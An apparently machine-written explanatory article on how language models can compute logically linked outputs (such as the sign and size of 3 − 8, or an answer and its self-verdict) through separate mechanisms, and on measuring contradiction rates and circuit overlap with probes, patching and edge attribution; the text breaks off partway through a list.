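# Linked answers computed by separate mechanisms in language models, and what consistency checks can show

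## What linked outputs are and how a model can compute them apart

A language model is a neural network that continues text, one small piece at a time. Given the problem 3 − 8, some of these models write 5, which has the right size but the wrong sign. Jobanputra, Walter and colleagues (2025) found in *Can LLMs subtract numbers?* that pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text, often make this error when the result is negative, but that versions further trained to follow instructions mostly write the minus sign.

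Linked outputs are two outputs of one model that logic or arithmetic requires to fit together, such as the sign and the size of a number. A consistency check compares linked outputs, and it can catch an error even when the right answer is unknown. For example, if a model writes 3 − 8 = 5 and also answers that 3 is smaller than 8, at least one of the two is wrong.

It is tempting to picture a single result inside the model, −5, as the source of everything it writes about the problem. Interpretability research, which studies how activity inside a network gives rise to its output, has found a messier arrangement. The components that cause one output can differ from those that cause another, even where both outputs concern the same small sum. Four pairs come up again and again:

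| Linked outputs | How they can contradict each other |
|---|---|
| Sign and size | The model computes 3 − 8 and writes 5. |
| Answer and verdict on that answer | The model adds 5 and 8 correctly, then accepts "5 + 8 = 16" as valid. |
| Answer and explanation | The model names one factor as decisive, then gives the same answer once that factor is gone. |
| Claim and confidence | The model puts its chance of being right at 95 percent, then gives other answers on most repeats. |

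In all but the first pair, the second output is about the first. In *Position*, a paper that argues for training models to be consistent, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) call such outputs "meta-level" because they describe or evaluate the model's own behaviour. The link between the two outputs is often looser than in arithmetic. A stated confidence of 95 percent doesn't contradict any single answer, so a mismatch only shows over several trials.

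### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words, word fragments or single characters) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of attention layers and MLP ("multi-layer perceptron") layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) explains that attention layers move information between token positions, while MLP layers process information within each position. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each with its own learned pattern for which positions to copy from and what to copy.

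The components communicate through the residual stream, a running vector at each position. Each component takes in the current vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. The vector at the top of the stack is therefore a sum of contributions from many components. After a rescaling step, the model compares this final vector $h$ with a stored vector $w_v$ for every token $v$ in its vocabulary. The inner product

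$$z_v = \langle h, w_v \rangle$$

is the token's score, or logit, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The model picks one token, appends it to the text and repeats the procedure for the next. One trip through the stack is a forward pass.

The order in which a model computes limits what one output can use from another. Each position can use information only from itself and earlier positions, and each layer can use only what the layers below it have produced at those positions. A result that first forms in layer 25 can therefore reach layer 15 only through the token the model writes, which enters at the first layer on the next pass.

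### Two ways for outputs to come apart

Because the final vector is a sum, separate components can each supply part of a result within one forward pass, with none of them holding the whole result. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave a model the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it completed with the single token "DAG". They traced three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path raised the score of tokens with the right letter in the right place, and "DAG" scored highest because the three contributions added up.

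A model can also compute parts of a number separately. When Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, adds 36 and 59, one path produces "near 92" and another produces "ends in 5", and 95 satisfies both. Lindsey and colleagues describe these paths as separate circuits. A circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces the model's behaviour on one task. The components that handle "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" also help the model predict the year in a journal citation, where the correct year was 1995. When the researchers swapped in the components for 9 plus 9, the prediction became 1998. Only the last digit changed, which supports the description of separate circuits. A natural fault in that path could plausibly change the last digit alone too.

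In another case from the same work, a prompt hides the word "bomb" in the initials of four other words. The model spelled out the word, but the paths that produced the letters never combined into a representation of it, and about 10 percent of the probability went to garbled versions such as "BOMH". Components that respond to harmful requests stayed mostly inactive until the model had written more. So a model can output a word correctly before its other components respond to what the word means.

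Lindsey and colleagues write that parallel mechanisms are "the rule, not the exception" in the prompts they examined. However, their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and it relies on a simplified stand-in for the model. The prompts it works on may well be the ones with clear, separable paths. Their examples show that a model can compute outputs separately within a single pass, but not how often this happens.

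A model can also compute linked outputs separately when they appear at different tokens. The model can use the first output when it computes the second, but whether it does varies from pair to pair. Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024), in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, trained small transformers only on arithmetic. According to the paper, the subtraction models determine the sign of the answer from a value that tracks borrowing between digits. They could use that value for the later digits too, but they attend to the sign they have already written instead.

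In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found that models store information about confidence at the line break just after the answer, then retrieve it at a later position when prompted for a rating. Steering (adding a chosen direction to the activations) at the position that produces the answer's first token had no effect on the rating. The rating therefore seems to depend on the finished answer rather than on the signals that selected it.

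A model may judge whether a sum is correct without using its own calculation of that sum. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) studied four small models and found that they check a sum in the middle layers but compute it mainly in higher ones. Because layers run in order, a check in the middle layers cannot use a result that only the higher layers complete. The models relied instead on attention heads that compare the numbers in the text for a surface match.

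When a model produces two linked outputs in separate conversations, it can't read one while producing the other. The outputs have only the model's weights in common, so any agreement must come from one mechanism running twice or from two mechanisms that both produce the right answer.

The error in 3 − 8 doesn't fit neatly on either side of this division. The minus sign is usually a separate token before the digits, so the model has to choose between "−" and a digit in its first pass. Once it writes 5, it has made the answer positive by leaving out the minus sign.

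### Why training does not force a shared mechanism

Training on text adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make observed continuations $y$ more probable in their contexts $x$:

$$\max_\theta \sum_{(x,y)} \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Each term in the training objective concerns one output in its own context, and no term compares the model's answers across contexts. Pres and colleagues extend the point to the usual forms of reinforcement learning, which reward one response at a time. The objective therefore allows the model to improve on each output by whichever route is easiest to learn. Training on arithmetic rewards correct digits, and training on worked solutions rewards explanations that sound like them. Lindsey and colleagues reason similarly that the model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in text, and learns to add through whatever circuits training builds.

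This argument is based on the form of the training objective, not on measurements. It shows that training permits separate mechanisms, but not that training produces them. Training also indirectly favours agreement when both outputs fall in one document, because most documents are consistent. If a text contains "3 − 8 = −5" and then "the result is negative", the model is rewarded in training for making the second statement fit the first. A reward that scores a whole response can also penalise a contradiction inside it. Pres and colleagues grant that consistency may emerge from ordinary training at scale, given regular data, a sufficiently expressive model and enough coverage, but they argue that easily available text is running out while inconsistencies persist.

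Sharing components between tasks can also be easier than learning separate ones. Quirke and colleagues copied parts of a trained addition model into a larger one, then trained it on both addition and subtraction. In one such model, 40 of the 48 inherited components ended up serving subtraction with positive answers, and 42 served addition, so most must have done both. The training objective did not require this reuse. These models have about 10 million parameters and do only arithmetic, and Quirke and colleagues don't claim that their findings transfer to large language models. Still, the models are a fair counterexample to the idea that training separates mechanisms by default.

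### Three explanations of a contradiction

Separate mechanisms are only one possible reason for two linked outputs to contradict each other. Here, a mechanism is the set of model components whose activity causes a given output. Two mechanisms are separate when they overlap so little that one can fail while the other works. Separation is a matter of degree and can vary from case to case. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that circuits found on different variants of one task can share few connections, and that a circuit from one variant can poorly reproduce the model's behaviour on another. A finding about single-digit subtraction may therefore not carry over to subtraction in a word problem. To test whether separate mechanisms compute the sign and size of an answer, researchers can disturb the components behind each one and check whether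 only that output changes.

A second possibility is readout failure, in which the right value is present in the model's activations but does not reach the output. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave a model of 0.6 billion parameters 1,200 candidate conclusions to logical arguments, half of them valid. It answered YES to every one. A probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, told valid from invalid with an AUC of 0.96. (AUC is the chance that a random valid case scores above a random invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

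The verdict got lost at the last step. When the model can answer only YES or NO, the choice depends on one number, the margin between the two logits:

$$m = z_{\text{YES}} - z_{\text{NO}}$$

A positive margin gives YES. The margins ranked the cases well, with an AUC of 0.89, but all of them were above zero, so the model always answered YES. Moving the threshold alone raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Villuri and colleagues distinguish this misplaced threshold from two other conditions. In the first, the verdict can be recovered with a probe but not from the margin, and repair requires access to the model's internals. In the second, it cannot be recovered from either, and there is nothing to repair. They found the second condition in a task about long paths through a grid, where the probe scored 0.58 and the margin 0.54.

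Models can fail to output facts in a similar way. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) found many wrong answers where the right answer's first token was decodable in the middle of the network, but the model output a different token. Raising the right token's support to the level typical of successful answers fixed the first token in most failures, for most of their models. Most of the full answers were still wrong, so a decodable first token doesn't mean the full answer is recoverable.

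Counts of readout failures need a baseline. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), a probe judged a candidate answer correctly while the model's output misjudged it in 32.0 percent of samples, and both were wrong in 18.0 percent. The 32.0 percent is weaker evidence of hidden knowledge than it may seem. The models' outputs were wrong half the time, so a coin toss in place of the probe would have been right when the output was wrong in 25 percent of samples.

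The most ordinary explanation is random variation. A model usually samples its next token from the probabilities, so one that gives "−" a probability of 60 percent and "5" a probability of 40 percent will drop the sign in about two runs out of five. Setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model take the most probable token every time, reduces the variation but doesn't always eliminate it. The AI company Thinking Machines notes in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that hosted models still give varying results at that setting, and *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (2026) cites several studies that found the same.

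The size of the noise depends heavily on the model. *DecoyCount* (2026), a benchmark of visual counting, ran every combination of model and condition three times before comparing them. The pooled standard deviation was 0.70 percent, so two single runs had to differ by about 1.93 percentage points to count as different. The noisiest combination, which used Kimi K3, had thirteen times the spread of the steadiest, which used GPT-6 Astra. A contradiction seen once in a noisy model is weak evidence about its mechanisms. An easy check is to ask both questions several times and see whether the contradiction persists.

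More than one explanation can hold at once, as the missing minus sign shows. Jobanputra and colleagues ran their pretrained models at temperature 0, and nearly all of them omitted the sign on most negative results, which is far too regular to be noise. Probes could still recover the sign from the final layer, which points to readout failure. But the probe result doesn't show how the models computed the sign and the size in earlier layers, where the two computations could share most of their mechanisms or almost none.

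## Stating the link and measuring how often it is broken

The contradiction rate is the share of cases in which two linked outputs break the rule that links them. It sounds like a simple count, but the same model can break the same kind of rule in most cases or in almost none, depending on how the tester asks. The measurement has five steps:

1. Write the rule that links outputs A and B. For "Is 3 smaller than 8?" and "Is 3 − 8 negative?", the two answers must be the same.
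2. Choose whether to ask for B in the same conversation as A or in a fresh one.
3. Fix the wording, the temperature and the amount of reasoning the model may do before it answers.
4. Ask each question several times, and measure how often the model contradicts itself on that question alone.
5. Count how often A and B break the rule, and compare the count with the result of step 4.

The rule linking the answers has to follow from the questions themselves. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave models a text and three possible labels for it, and repeated in every question that exactly one label applies. Without that sentence, a model could reasonably give high probabilities to two labels at once, and a total above 1 would not break any rule.

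### Same conversation or a fresh one

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for the probabilities of related future events, such as a film reaching a given review score. They used 30 scenarios, ten for each of three rules. Two of the rules are that the probabilities of outcomes covering every possibility must sum to one, and that a broader event must be at least as probable as a narrower one inside it. When they asked each question in a separate chat, the answers broke the rules in more than half of the scenarios for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the related questions in one dialogue, the share fell to 10 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one scenario in 30 for Gemma 4 31B.

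Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, found the same pattern with 14 linked events about a stock's next-day return. When they asked the model GPT-OSS-120B about all 14 in one query, the inconsistency fell almost to the level rounding would produce.

A low rate of broken links in a shared conversation shows that the model can apply the rule to an answer it has already given, while a low rate across fresh conversations shows that the answers agree even when the model can't see the earlier one. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) points out that forecasting systems that query a language model separately for each event have no mechanism that enforces consistency. Fresh conversations are usually better for catching errors, because in a shared conversation a model that fits B to a wrong A will repeat the error and pass the check.

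A shared conversation also introduces bias. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) reports that models rate their own earlier output more favourably than identical text attributed to another model.

### Wording and noise

Small changes in wording can greatly affect the contradiction rate. Andrews and Sarkar added a short, irrelevant note from the person requesting the forecast, such as a remark that their phone battery was at 70 percent. The rules linking the events stayed the same, but most of the seven notes raised the inconsistency, in some cases about tenfold. A contradiction rate therefore describes a model under one particular wording.

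Repeating each question shows how much contradiction to expect from noise. Suppose a model's usual answers fit together, but each answer flips by chance with probability $a$. Two runs of question A disagree with probability $2a(1-a)$, because one must flip and the other must not. If B is equally noisy, A and B break the rule with the same probability. The disagreement rate between repeated runs is therefore a noise floor, and only a contradiction rate above it needs another explanation. If one question is noisier than the other, the average of their two repeat rates approximates the floor well.

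At a temperature of 1, GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs for 95 percent of Andrews and Sarkar's questions, so random variation between runs explains little of its inconsistency.

Variation between runs can also account for most of the inconsistency a tester sees. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) used ARC puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. It set five tasks on each rule, such as writing a program that applies it, judging whether new pairs follow it and repairing a pair that breaks it. GPT-5.4 passed all five tasks on 185 of 400 puzzles in one run and on 188 in another. It passed only 146 puzzles in both runs, so its results were less stable than the similar totals suggest.

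Beger and colleagues then took 20 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had passed and compared two ways of using five questions. Giving the model five different tasks once each exposed at least one failure in 25.5 percent of trials, compared with 20.2 percent for giving it one task five times. Most of the failures that a cross-task check would find here also turn up when a tester repeats one task. Without the noisiest task, the rates were closer, at 15.0 and 14.4 percent.

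### The rate for two yes/no answers

Suppose a model answers question A correctly with probability $p$ and question B with probability $q$. Both are yes/no questions, and under the rule, the answer to either one determines the answer to the other. Two right answers satisfy the rule, and so do two wrong ones, because reversing both answers preserves the relation between them. The answers contradict each other exactly when one is right and the other is wrong.

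Let $r$ be the probability that both are right. Then A alone is right with probability $p - r$ and B alone with probability $q - r$, so the contradiction rate is

$$d = (p - r) + (q - r) = p + q - 2r$$

The covariance of being correct, $c = r - pq$, measures how much more often the two answers are right together than they would be if their errors were independent. Substituting $r = pq + c$ gives

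$$d = p(1-q) + q(1-p) - 2c$$

When $p = q = 0.9$ and errors are independent, $c = 0$ and the rate is 0.09 + 0.09, or 18 percent. If errors are fully shared, both answers are right in 90 percent of cases, so $c = 0.9 - 0.81 = 0.09$ and the rate is 0.18 − 0.18 = 0, even though the model's accuracy is the same.

Real errors usually fall between these cases, since a hard topic makes both questions harder. GPT-5.4 passed all five of Beger and colleagues' tasks on 46.6 percent of attempts, whereas independent errors would have given 34.0 percent. Beger and colleagues expected such a gap because puzzles vary in difficulty. This variation alone can make $c$ positive and lower the contradiction rate, even if separate mechanisms produce the two answers.

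A low rate does not by itself show that a model is accurate. Shared errors can bring the rate to zero at any level of accuracy. The formula also gives the same result if $p$ and $q$ are replaced by $1-p$ and $1-q$, so with independent errors a model that is right 10 percent of the time has the same 18 percent rate as one right 90 percent of the time. As an extreme example, Andrews and Sarkar describe a perfectly consistent forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150 percent.

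Knowing $c$ would help, but a tester normally needs the right answers to calculate it. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measures a related quantity, how much different models' mistakes overlap after adjusting for chance. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) notes that the labels needed to measure shared error are missing where oversight matters most.

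### Generator-validator consistency

In the best-known measurement of this kind, a model produces an answer and then judges it. In September 2023, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, then answered "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15. Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) give this example in *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* and call agreement between the two answers generator-validator consistency.

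They also found that a model asked only whether its own answers were right could score 100 percent by approving all of them. So for some tasks they randomly requested either a right or a wrong answer, and counted the model as consistent only if its verdict matched the request. For others they showed the model its answer beside an alternative, in random order, and asked which was better. Under either design, a model that always gives the same verdict scores about 50 percent. GPT-4 was consistent in 75.8 percent of cases on average, ranging from 52.0 percent on a task with conflicting instructions to 95.3 percent on factual questions.

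Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, applied the idea to 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. They asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, such as a slant rhyme, then asked it in a separate query whether the result was an example of that concept. They doubled the share of mismatches so that a score of 1 would mean chance. The contradiction rates in the table below are half their scores.

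More recently, Beger and colleagues ran the program that a model had written for a puzzle's rule and compared the program's output with the same model's verdicts on new pairs of grids.

| Measurement | Model | Contradiction rate |
|---|---|---|
| Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023, average over tasks | GPT-3.5 | 20.9% |
| | GPT-4 | 24.2% |
| | Alpaca-30B | 40.1% |
| Mancoridis and colleagues, 2025, concepts | GPT-4o | 32% |
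| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.5% |
| | DeepSeek-R1 | 2% |
| | o3-mini | 1.5% |
| Beger and colleagues, 2026, program against verdict | GPT-5.4 | 6.4% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 9.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 11.8% |

The tasks differ too much for the table to show a trend over time. Within the 2025 study, though, the two listed models that reason at length before answering have far lower rates than the two that do not.

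Beger and colleagues put more weight on the cases where a model's program was correct but its answer on another task was wrong. The two agreed in only 21.1 percent of these cases, which the researchers take as direct evidence that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. The low agreement does count against the idea that the model was consistently following a wrong rule. But much of the disagreement follows from how the cases were selected, because if one yes/no answer is right and the other is wrong, they must contradict each other. The overall rates in the table are more useful for comparing models.

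### Negation and paraphrase

Gu and Chen (2026), in *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, wrote 350 logic questions and four rewordings of each. Some rewordings reverse the correct answer ("Is the ground not wet?") and others preserve it. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9 percent of the original questions correctly, but it answered both the original and all four rewordings correctly for only 60.3 percent. For 38.6 percent, it answered the original correctly and at least one rewording incorrectly.

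How often GPT-5.4-mini got both the original and the reworded question right depended on the kind of rewording. It did so in 98.7 percent of cases for the passive voice, 84.6 percent for double negation, and 72.4 percent when a statement such as "if it is raining, the ground is wet" became "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". The reasoning model o4-mini got all five versions right for 96.9 percent of questions.

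Gu and Chen call their main score consistency, but it also requires every answer to be correct. On their questions about "all" and "some", GPT-5.4 with its reasoning effort set to high fell from 92 to 20 percent, largely because it wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" 119 times out of 250. A model that gave this wrong answer to all five versions of a question would be consistent but would still fail the test.

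*RoParQ* (2025) instead measures the effect of paraphrase by how much accuracy varies. It takes the standard deviation of accuracy across rewordings of each question, averages it over a dataset and reports the negative base-2 logarithm, so each extra point means half the spread. This measure has the opposite weakness to Gu and Chen's, because a model that gets every rewording wrong has no spread.

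### Probabilities that must fit together

For probabilities, the tester has to decide how large a mismatch counts as a violation. If $s$ is the probability the model gives that a statement is true and $n$ the probability it gives that the negation is true, the rule is $s + n = 1$ and the size of the mismatch is $|s + n - 1|$.

Li, He and Li tested Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off, on 480 pairs of a statement and its negation. When they took the probabilities from the scores of the first answer token, the sum for each pair differed from one by 0.293 on average, and the model in effect answered "no" to both the statement and its negation in 196 pairs. When the model wrote its probabilities as numbers, the average difference was 0.122. The measured inconsistency therefore also depends on how the tester reads the answer.

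Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, had a smaller average miss than Qwen. Its average was 0.064, still about five times its noise floor. But Jev missed by more than 0.1 in 19.0 percent of pairs, against 11.9 percent for Qwen's written probabilities. Which model is more consistent therefore depends on the measure, and reporting only one would hide this.

Checking linked events in pairs can miss inconsistencies that involve three or more. Andrews and Sarkar instead find the coherent set of probabilities closest to the stated ones and report the largest change needed to reach it. In one case, a model gave 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two events that cannot both happen, but 0.8167 to the event that one or the other happens. The first two numbers add up to 0.0334 less than the third, and moving each of the three by about 0.011 removes the gap. Across 15 models, including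 Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average largest change ranged from 0.002 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. Adding events never lowers this measure, so it allows fair comparisons only on the same set of events.

### The same fact in a short and a long answer

A model may state a date correctly when asked for it alone but get it wrong in a longer answer. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters for each of 3,000 facts, once alone and once in a long question that covered five facts. In nearly every model, the two answers were both right or both wrong for 73 to 78 percent of facts.

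Every model was wrong in both formats more often than it was right in both, even though this looks like fair agreement. The score counts two wrong answers as aligned even when they differ. For a war that lasted from 264 to 241 BCE, "264 to 243 BCE" and "264 to 241 AD" count as a match, although they contradict each other. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues chose this definition to separate missing knowledge from failed retrieval. Measuring the contradiction rate requires comparing the two answers directly.

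### False positives

Some apparent contradictions come from the test. A model may read an ambiguous question in two ways and give a reasonable answer to each. Beger and colleagues warn that the examples in an ARC puzzle may fit more than one rule, so a model could write a program for one rule and judge new pairs by another. Double negatives cause a similar problem. A model may misread "not contradiction", for example, and "contradiction" was one of Li, He and Li's labels. When they repeated their comparison without such labels, Jev still did better than Qwen's first-token probabilities.

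A different answer can also be reasonable when the context changes between A and B. For example, a news headline shown with only one of two forecasts could justify different probabilities. How an argument is presented can also affect the answer. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that seven models changed their answers more often when the prompt attributed a counterargument to the model itself than when it presented the counterargument anonymously, with an average difference of 7.1 percentage points.

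One version of the generator-validator check wrongly requires a model to give high probability to every answer it judges valid. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (Rodriguez, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why a valid answer can have low probability. "Heart attack" and "myocardial infarction" can both be correct, but the first is more common, and when a question has seven right answers, the model must divide probability among them. The paper proposes taking the answer's log-probability and subtracting its log-probability when the prompt asks for a wrong answer, which roughly cancels the effect of common wording.

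Scoring errors are the last source. According to *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), much of models' reported sensitivity to wording arises because simple scoring rules mark correct outputs as wrong. A model used as the judge also makes errors. The judge that Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used agreed with a human on 92.0 percent of short answers and 94.8 percent of long ones. If its errors were independent, it would report a mismatch for about 12 percent of facts even if none existed, according to the formula for $d$ with these two accuracies. A measured rate of 25 percent would then correspond to a true rate of about 17 percent.

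## Testing whether two outputs share a mechanism

A contradiction rate above the noise floor shows that two linked outputs are inconsistent, but not why. Finding the cause requires access to the model's weights and activations. The tests below are ordered roughly from weakest to strongest. A probe only reads activations, while the other tests change something inside the model and measure the effect on the output.

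### Probes

A linear probe multiplies a vector of activations by learned weights and predicts a property from the result. If a probe can recover the sign of 3 − 8 from layer 20, that layer holds the sign in a simple form. Even this modest conclusion needs a check, because a probe can score well by memorising which words go with which labels. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the usual control task, in which the researcher gives words random labels and trains a second probe on them. If the second probe does about as well as the first, the first one's accuracy may come mostly from memorisation.

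A probe may also read information that the model never uses. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads truthfulness from Gemma-2-9B while the model judges factual statements under an instruction to deceive. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few active features. They ranked the features first by how heavily the probe weighted them, then by how strongly the model's choice between "True" and "False" responded to them. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings.

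When Tiwari and colleagues removed features that appeared on both lists, 13 to 27 percent of the model's answers flipped, depending on how many features they removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. When they chose the features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed to 12.2 versus 8.5 percent. So the features that the probe reads differ from those that the model uses, but less sharply than the first results suggested.

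A component can also affect an answer that a probe can barely read from it. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this at positions in the middle layers of vision models that count objects. A failed probe therefore doesn't show that a component has no effect on the answer.

For linked outputs, probes are most useful for diagnosing readout failure. They can't show whether two outputs share a mechanism, because two probes may read the sign and the size from the same layer whether one mechanism or two computed them.

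### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another to see what changes in the output. Bertolazzi and colleagues describe it as three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model reads a prompt that gives the output of interest, and the researcher stores the activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model reads a similar prompt that gives a different output.
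3. In the patched run, the model reads the corrupted prompt again, but the researcher replaces one component's activations with the stored ones.

The component's indirect effect is the difference it makes to some measure $P$ of the output, such as the margin between two logits:

$$\text{IE} = P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

Suppose the clean prompt is "3 − 8 =" and the corrupted prompt is "8 − 3 =", so the answers, −5 and 5, differ only in sign. Let $P$ be the logit of "−" minus the logit of "5", with a value of 2 in the clean run and −3 in the corrupted run. If patching one attention head raises $P$ from −3 to −1, the head's indirect effect is 2, which is 40 percent of the gap in $P$ between the two runs.

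To study the size instead, the researcher can compare "3 − 8 = −" with "3 − 9 = −", where the sign stays the same and the digit changes from 5 to 6. A component with a large effect in both comparisons contributes to both outputs. The main strength of patching for linked outputs is that a well-chosen pair of prompts varies one output and holds the other fixed.

A simpler intervention, zero-ablation, sets a component's activations to zero. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) warn against it in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* because activations are seldom zero in normal use. Zeroing a component can put the model in a state it never otherwise enters, and performance may fall even if the component has nothing to do with the task. Patching makes this less likely because it uses activations that the model produced on a similar prompt.

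### Circuit discovery by edge attribution

Patching one component at a time is slow. Researchers often study edges, the connections through which one component's output feeds another, and even a model of 1.5 billion parameters has 84,715 of them at each token position in Bertolazzi and colleagues' analysis. Edge attribution patching estimates all their effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which computes gradients. For an activation $z$, the estimate is

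$$\widehat{\text{IE}} = (z_{\text{clean}} - z_{\text{corrupted}}) \cdot \frac{\partial P}{\partial z}$$

The estimate for each edge is the difference in activation between the prompts, multiplied by how steeply the output measure responds to that activation, using the gradient from the corrupted run. The researcher keeps the edges with the largest estimates, positive or negative, and adds more until the circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

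To check a circuit, the researcher runs the clean prompt with every edge outside the circuit carrying activations from the corrupted one. If $m$ is the full model's score on the task, $m_\emptyset$ its score on corrupted input and $m_C$ the score with only the circuit intact, the circuit's faithfulness is

$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

A value of 1 means the circuit accounts for the whole score. Hanna and colleagues accept circuits with a value of 0.85 or higher, while Bertolazzi and colleagues search for circuits with values between 0.99 and 1.01 on a similar measure.

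With a circuit for each output, the researcher can measure how much they share. Circuit overlap is the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in the smaller circuit:

$$\text{overlap}(C_1, C_2) = \frac{|C_1 \cap C_2|}{\min(|C_1|, |C_2|)}$$

Bertolazzi and colleagues applied this to two kinds of error in short word problems. In one, the sum is wrong ("5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 13 apples"). In the other, the sum is right but the final answer is wrong ("5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples"). For Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the circuit that detects the first error has 245 edges and the one that detects the second has 53. They share 49 edges, so the overlap is 49/53, or 0.92. Two random sets of these sizes would share fewer than one edge on average. This is good evidence that one mechanism detects both kinds of error.

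Dividing the 49 shared edges by the 249 distinct edges in the two circuits (245 + 53 − 49) gives a very different number, 0.20. Because the circuits differ so much in size, this fraction could not have exceeded 53/245, or 0.22, even if the smaller circuit lay entirely inside the larger one. Part of the size difference arises because the larger circuit includes edges found in at least five of eight sentence templates, while the smaller includes only those found in all eight.

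High overlap doesn't guarantee that the shared edges alone can reproduce most of the model's behaviour. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the 49 shared edges alone recovered about 79 percent of the model's behaviour on the first kind of error and 83 percent on the second. In the version trained for mathematics, the overlap was almost the same, at 0.91, but the 20 shared edges recovered only 47 percent on each. Researchers who report overlap should therefore also test the shared edges alone.

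Two mechanisms can have components in common that are not enough for either mechanism on their own. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) compares sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's answers resemble a language disorder such as aphasia, with one set found on each of two tasks. In all seven pairs of sets that had heads in common, removing only the shared heads failed to reproduce the disorder on either task, and so did removing only the unshared heads.

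### How much overlap to expect

An overlap figure is hard to interpret without others to compare it with. Hanna and colleagues provide comparison figures from five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. They compared circuits for formal language tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and functional tasks, such as naming a country's capital or remembering which box holds an apple. If models have a distinct system for grammar, circuits for formal tasks should overlap heavily with each other and little with circuits for functional tasks.

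The median overlap between a formal and a functional task, measured as shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit, was 0.11. But the median between two formal tasks was only 0.15. The highest overlap, 0.43, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country a capital belongs to, which are nearly the same task in reverse. In Llama-3 8B, simple arithmetic overlapped little with the task of choosing a year later than a given one. Calculating with numbers and comparing them may therefore use fairly different circuits, as they would have to if a model gives contradictory answers about 3 − 8 and whether 3 is smaller than 8.

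Much of the overlap that did exist came from a core shared by every circuit. This core included all of the model's MLP layers, and leaving out its edges cut the circuits to half their size or less. Two outputs can share this core merely because the same transformer produced both.

Hanna and colleagues then measured how well one task's circuit could perform another task, which they call cross-task faithfulness. It separated the two groups more clearly than overlap had. The median was 0.11 between formal tasks and 0.14 between functional tasks, but only 0.01 in one direction and 0.05 in the other across the groups. Grouping tasks by this measure also put all the formal tasks together, which grouping by overlap had not done. In the published version (2026), they conclude that formal tasks share a set of mechanisms, although not every task needs all of them.

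Cross-task faithfulness is arguably the better measure for linked outputs because it depends most on the edges that matter most to the output, while overlap gives every edge the same weight. An overlap of 0.15 is also weak evidence of separate mechanisms, since about half of the pairs of formal tasks score no higher. If the circuits for two linked outputs overlap about as much as the circuits for two wordings of the same question, there is little reason to call their mechanisms separate.

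### Short and long answers to the same fact

Obaid ul Islam and colleagues used overlap to study contradictions directly, asking models about the same facts in short and long questions. In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3 percent for the first fact requested to 30.1 percent for the fifth. Errors also ran in streaks. After three wrong facts in a row, the models got the next one right 24 percent of the time, compared with a baseline of 45 percent.

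To look for a cause, the researchers took 240 pairs of short and long answers from four Qwen models of about 1 to 4 billion parameters. In half of the pairs both answers were right, and in the other half only one was. Using zero-ablation, they found the smallest set of components that recovered at least 90 percent of the correct token's logit, then compared the sets for the short and long answers in six ways:

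- shared components divided by the size of the smaller set
- shared components divided by all components in either set
- the correlation of importance scores, calculated separately for attention heads and for MLP layers
- the correlation of importance rankings, again calculated separately for each

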